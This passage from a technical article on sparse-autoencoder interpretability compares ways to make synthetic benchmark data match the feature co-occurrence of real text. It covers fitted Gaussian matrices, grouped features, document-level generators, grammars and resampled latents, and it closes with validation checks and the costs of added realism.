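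| Dependence that changes with context | What a latent mixes in when kinds of text are combined | Prediction only | No, each kind of text needs its own |
| Continuity within documents | Whether autoencoders that use earlier tokens have an advantage | Fairly good on language models, with mixed replications | No, samples must come in sequences |
| New combinations at test time | Whether a linear probe is reliable | Good on synthetic data, untested on text | No, training and test need different settings |

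## How can a test set match the co-occurrence of real text?

A researcher can make co-occurrence more realistic by estimating it from text, building it into a generator by hand, or reusing feature firings from real text. These options differ in how realistic they are and in whether the researcher still knows the true features, and knowing them is the reason to use synthetic data.

| Source of the firings | Preserves | Loses | Are the true features known? |
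|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian matrix fitted to text | Frequencies and most pairs | Exclusion in groups, nesting, larger groups, documents | Yes |
| Features that fire in groups | Simple topics, exclusion between groups | Nesting, overlapping topics, documents | Yes |
| Document-level generator | Whatever the researcher builds in | Whatever the researcher leaves out | Yes |
| Formal grammar | Nesting, word order | Links between sentences, most of meaning | The grammar's variables are, but not the features of a network trained on it |
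| Latents resampled from a language model | Frequencies, and co-occurrence if whole patterns stay together | Features without a latent | Yes, but they are latents |
| Words in real documents | All co-occurrence among the chosen words | Everything that isn't a word | Yes, but they are words |

### Fitting the matrix

The smallest change is to keep the Gaussian threshold and replace the random matrix with a fitted one. The researcher measures how often each pair of features fires on the same token, finds the Gaussian correlation that produces that rate, and enters it in the matrix.

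The result often isn't a valid correlation matrix. *The Ising decoder* (2010), which simulates neurons with the same method, uses the closest valid matrix instead. The paper reports the correlations measured in the output, because the method can't match the target correlations exactly.

The closest valid matrix can be far from the intended one. For the ten exclusive languages, every pair needs a correlation of −1, but the closest valid matrix gives every pair −1/9. As in the earlier example, most of the joint firings remain, and the program gives no warning. Fitting the matrix is still a good first experiment because it shows how much of the problem comes from random entries alone.

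### Firing features in groups

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, divided 512 features into 12 groups instead of using a matrix. For each sample, they picked one group at random and switched on three of its features.

The paper also gives the number of active features as 36, which would require all 12 groups to be active, with three features each. If only one group is active, two features from the same group have a lift of about 8, and features from different groups never fire together. If all 12 are active, the groups would produce no positive correlation. Features from different groups would be independent, and two from the same group would have a lift of about 0.7, because only three features in each group can fire at once.

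If the program picks each group equally often, the feature frequencies are also more even than the formula suggests. Applied across all features, the formula would make the first about 170 times as likely as the last. With equal group picks, it affects only the choice within a group, where the most frequent feature fires at most 1.5 times as often as the rarest. Anyone who writes a new generator should measure its output.

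### A document-level generator

A generator can combine groups with nesting and continuity by making its choices in order, from the document down to the individual concept.

For each document:

1. Draw one language.
2. Draw the share of each topic, as in latent Dirichlet allocation.
3. Draw a short list of recurring concepts that suit these topics, and give each a high rate in this document.

For each token in the document:

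4. Keep the previous token's topic with a fixed probability. Otherwise draw a topic from the document's shares.
5. Draw a concept from that topic, using the raised rates, and look up its word in the document's language.
6. Switch on the features for the language, topic, concept and word, and every feature that these imply.
7. Draw strengths and add up the directions, as in SynthSAEBench. Store the activation with its document and position.

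Suppose the program draws French, then a topic share of 100% for trials, and then "harpsichord" as a recurring concept. The result is a 500-token article about a stolen harpsichord. Two of its tokens appear below, with one from a French recipe for comparison. (*Avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and *clavecin* means "harpsichord".)

| Document | Word | Features that fire |
|---|---|---|
| Article | *avocat* | "in French", "about a trial", "lawyer", "person", "noun", "is the word *avocat*", "starts with A" |
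| Article | *clavecin* | "in French", "about a trial", "harpsichord", "musical instrument", "noun", "is the word *clavecin*", "starts with C" |
| Recipe | *avocat* | "in French", "about a recipe", "avocado", "food", "noun", "is the word *avocat*", "starts with A" |

Step 1 produces the exclusion. All 500 tokens are in French, so none are in German, and this works as well for 100 languages as for ten.

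Step 6 creates nesting by switching on the parents of every active child. SynthSAEBench instead switches off children whose parents are inactive. Switching parents on removes no firings, so the generator needs no compensation formula, and a child can have several parents. However, a researcher can't set a parent's frequency directly, because it depends on the frequencies of its children.

Step 3 produces bursts. Suppose one document in 1,000 has "harpsichord" on its list, and the concept fires on 0.5% of the tokens in those documents. If the first half of a document mentions it, the probability that the 250-token second half does too is $1 - 0.995^{250}$, or 71%, the same as Church's figure for "Noriega". If tokens were independent and the overall frequency were the same, the probability would be about 0.1%.

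Matching how co-occurrence depends on context takes no separate step. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", so the feature "is the word *avocat*" always occurs with "person" in articles about trials and never does in recipes, much like "bat" and "animal" in the earlier example.

This generator describes text, but a language model's activations contain information about more than the current word. In the table, only seven features fire on each token, far fewer than in SynthSAEBench. One could imitate attention by letting a concept stay on for some tokens after its word. The curves Luo and colleagues measured for natural and spliced documents suggest how long it should stay on, though they describe latents, not features.

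### Formal grammars

A probabilistic grammar generates sentences by replacing symbols step by step. It might replace "sentence" with "subject, verb, object", then "subject" with "adjective, noun", until only words remain. Each replacement rule has a probability. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) notes that the hidden symbols can stand for abstract meaning as well as syntax. The rules produce nesting and order within a sentence without any extra mechanism.

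But *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) points out that sentences from a fixed grammar are independent of each other. It suggests adjusting the rules with a second set of weights for each document, which is similar to drawing a topic first.

Researchers usually train a network on the generated text and then study its activations. Menon, Krueger and colleagues did this in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), using grammars for matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English. Their small transformers produced valid strings more than 99% of the time. Autoencoders trained on the transformers' activations had latents for bracket depth and parts of speech. But setting the adjective latent to values from strongly negative to strongly positive hardly changed the share of adjectives in the output. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reuses the English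 grammar to compare types of autoencoder.

So the researchers knew the grammar but not which features the transformer used to follow it. One could avoid this problem by treating the grammar's symbols as features and giving each a random direction, without training a network. This would make the true features known but give up any realism in how a network represents them.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead passed grammar-generated sentences through existing language models. They labelled 382,459 sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and made chosen labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together. Linear probes identified the concepts about equally well at training-data correlations up to 0.5, but worse above that. The performance of an autoencoder trained on the differences between pairs of activations stayed steady up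 to 1.0.

It is unclear what 1.0 means here. According to the paper, sentiment remains evenly distributed outside science, so with four equally common domains and three sentiments, the firing correlation can't exceed 0.58 even if every science sentence is positive. The researchers may have used another measure or changed the mixture of sentences. Either way, they varied only one pair of common labels, so the result doesn't apply to thousands of rare features.

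### Resampling latents

An autoencoder trained on a language model already provides firings from real text. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether new combinations of latents behave like real activations. One method picked latents at random. Another replaced each active latent with one of similar frequency. A more careful version of this also preserved how similar each latent's direction was to the strongest latent's.

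They then moved a real activation in small steps towards the synthetic one and recorded where the model's final layer changed most abruptly. They compared the results with those for real targets using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match. The gap was 0.11 for the careful method, 0.28 for matched frequencies, and 0.45 for random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

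Much of the careful method's advantage came from its targets being closer to the starting point. When the researchers divided every path into 100 equal steps, the gaps were 0.27 and 0.22, and randomly picked latents did slightly better than both, at 0.19. In a separate test, small changes to real activations affected the model less than small changes to any synthetic ones.

None of these methods preserves which latents fire together, and Giglemiani and colleagues leave that to future work. A simple way would be to record which latents fire on each token of real documents, give each latent a new random direction, and replay the recorded patterns in order. The replayed latents would be the true features of the new data, and they would occur in the same pairs, triples and bursts as in the real documents.

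### Copying an autoencoder's mistakes

Fitting a generator to an autoencoder's latents, or replaying them, is circular if the aim is to test autoencoders, because the data then include the failures the test should detect. For example, "short" is nested within "starts with S", but absorption makes their latents look mutually exclusive. Data that copy this pattern contain no nested pair to absorb, so another autoencoder may score well on them even if it would absorb such features in real text.

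Hedging can create false associations between latents. Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 each fire on one in 1,000 samples. Feature 1 is independent of the other two, but feature 3 fires on half of the samples where feature 2 does. Feature 2 has no latent of its own, and the latent for feature 1 has mixed in enough of feature 2 to fire on a tenth of the samples where feature 2 occurs. The latents for features 1 and 3 then have a lift of about 46, although features 1 and 3 are independent.

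Splitting one concept across many latents causes a third distortion. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, which language models often store along a curve. Each latent may cover only a narrow range of such a concept's values. These latents rarely fire together, but that reflects how the autoencoder divided the curve, not how separate features occur together.

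They fitted an Ising model to find latents that belong together. They argue that covariance mixes direct links with indirect ones, such as those through a shared topic, while an Ising coupling is zero when two latents are independent given all the others. The model can separate out the effect of a shared topic only if the topic has latents of its own. The theorem behind the method also requires every pattern of firings to be possible, but a TopK autoencoder fixes the number of active latents, so some patterns can't occur.

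Their synthetic test shows how much the couplings depend on the autoencoder. They built each sample from four of 48 known shapes, then trained autoencoders on the same data with different numbers of active latents (L0). The couplings matched the shapes clearly when L0 was about 8 to 16, but were weak at lower values and fragmented at higher ones. A generator fitted to these couplings would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of L0.

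Good scores on standard quality measures don't guarantee that an autoencoder is a trustworthy source of co-occurrence statistics either. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. A useful control would be to measure co-occurrence in both kinds. Statistics that match may reflect the general shape of the activations rather than specific features.

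Comparing one autoencoder's latents with another's reduces the circularity. The researcher adjusts the generator until an autoencoder trained on its output has the same co-occurrence statistics as one trained on Gemma. Both sets of latents are then affected by absorption and hedging, so neither has to be treated as the true features. But several different generators could produce matching statistics, and each attempt requires training another autoencoder.

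### Words as features

Word counts avoid the circularity, because checking whether a document contains "verdict" doesn't require an autoencoder. In the Wikipedia data of Prieto and colleagues, all the pairs and larger groups of words come from real text. But each sample records only which words appear in a long passage, so order and repetition are lost. Using single tokens as samples wouldn't help by itself, because each token contains only one word, so no two features could occur together.

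A richer version would use rules to label each token with its word, first letter, part of speech, language and document source. Each label would get a random direction, and the activations would keep the order of the text. The labels would then co-occur exactly as these properties do in the text, without any fitting. For example, every token labeled "short" would also be labeled "starts with S".

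These labels don't show which features a language model itself uses. A model may use different features for two senses of "bat", or one feature for several words with the same meaning. It may also represent things that no simple rule can detect, such as irony. Recovering word labels well is evidence that an autoencoder can handle real co-occurrence, but the features in a model may occur together differently.

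### Checks against held-out text

A generator fitted to pairwise co-occurrence will reproduce it, so a match on those statistics means little. A better check uses statistics the generator wasn't fitted to, measured on documents it hasn't seen. Word labels and rule-based labels are suitable because they don't depend on an autoencoder. Splitting the real corpus by document and comparing the two halves also shows how close a match one can expect.

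The researcher sorts features into bands by frequency, then compares the whole distribution of lift between the test set and real text for each pair of bands, because an average can hide a few strong associations among many feature pairs that never fire together. For the rarest bands, only strong positive associations are measurable.

A test set made by thresholding a Gaussian can match real text on every pair of features and still differ on triples. In the earlier topic example, with features that each fire on 1% of samples, three given features fire together about 1,000 times in a million samples, while the fitted Gaussian model gives about 1,700. There are too many triples to count them all, so it makes sense to sample some from within topics and some across them. Comparing the distribution of the number of features that fire per sample takes little compute and provides an additional check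 on larger groups.

To check repetition, the researcher can run Church's split-half counts for each frequency band. Splicing together sentences from different documents, as Luo and colleagues did, shows what the result would be without continuity. A generator fails this check if it matches only the spliced text.

The last check is to compute lift separately for each kind of text. The kinds should be defined independently of the generator, for example by document source, because topics fitted to the same co-occurrence data would make the test too easy. If most lifts are close to 1 within each kind, a topic mixture is enough. If some pairs occur together more often than chance in code but less often than chance in prose, the generator has to reproduce that difference too.

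### What realism costs

Each added structure brings settings that nobody knows how to choose, a problem Chanin and Garriga-Alonso already acknowledge for SynthSAEBench. The document-level generator adds the number of topics, how long they last, which concepts recur and how often. Fitting these settings to text replaces some arbitrary choices, but others remain, such as what counts as a topic.

Realistic dependence can also mislead the metrics. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, examine a common score that matches each feature with the latent whose values correlate with it best. If a latent is simply the sum of two equally variable features with correlation $\rho$, its correlation with each is

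$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0.71 for uncorrelated features but 0.97 at $\rho = 0.9$. The latent gets a nearly perfect score without separating them. SynthSAEBench's feature match compares directions, so it doesn't have this problem.

Strict rules can also make a feature redundant. If exactly one of ten language features always fires, any nine of them determine the tenth, so an autoencoder can leave out "in English" without losing information. Joshi and colleagues find that existing metrics can't distinguish this from the loss of a feature that mattered. It would be sensible to repeat the controls in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* before using a new generator. They include a perfect autoencoder built by hand, two with random weights and one with shuffled directions.

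Diagnosis also gets harder, because ten structures that a researcher can switch on or off make 1,024 versions of the data. SynthSAEBench reports training times of 15 to 20 minutes per autoencoder on one H100 GPU. At that rate, training five types on every version would take about two months. A researcher could instead remove each structure in turn from the full generator and add each one to the simplest version. Including the two starting versions, that makes 22 versions and about 32 hours of training. If a structure affects the results when removed but not when added, or the reverse, its effect depends on the other structures.

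Shuffling real feature firings can also remove some of their structure while keeping the rest. Shuffling whole tokens across the corpus removes the continuity between neighboring tokens but keeps every combination of features that fire together on a token. Shuffling each feature separately among documents of the same kind removes the dependence between features within that kind but keeps the effect of mixing different kinds of documents.

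Small models are still better for isolating a cause. If a latent for "lawyer" contains part of "judge" in the full generator, the reason could be a shared topic, a shared parent, too few latents or a low L0. In the earlier model with two features and one latent, only the correlation between the features' firings changed between runs, so only that correlation could explain the mixing.
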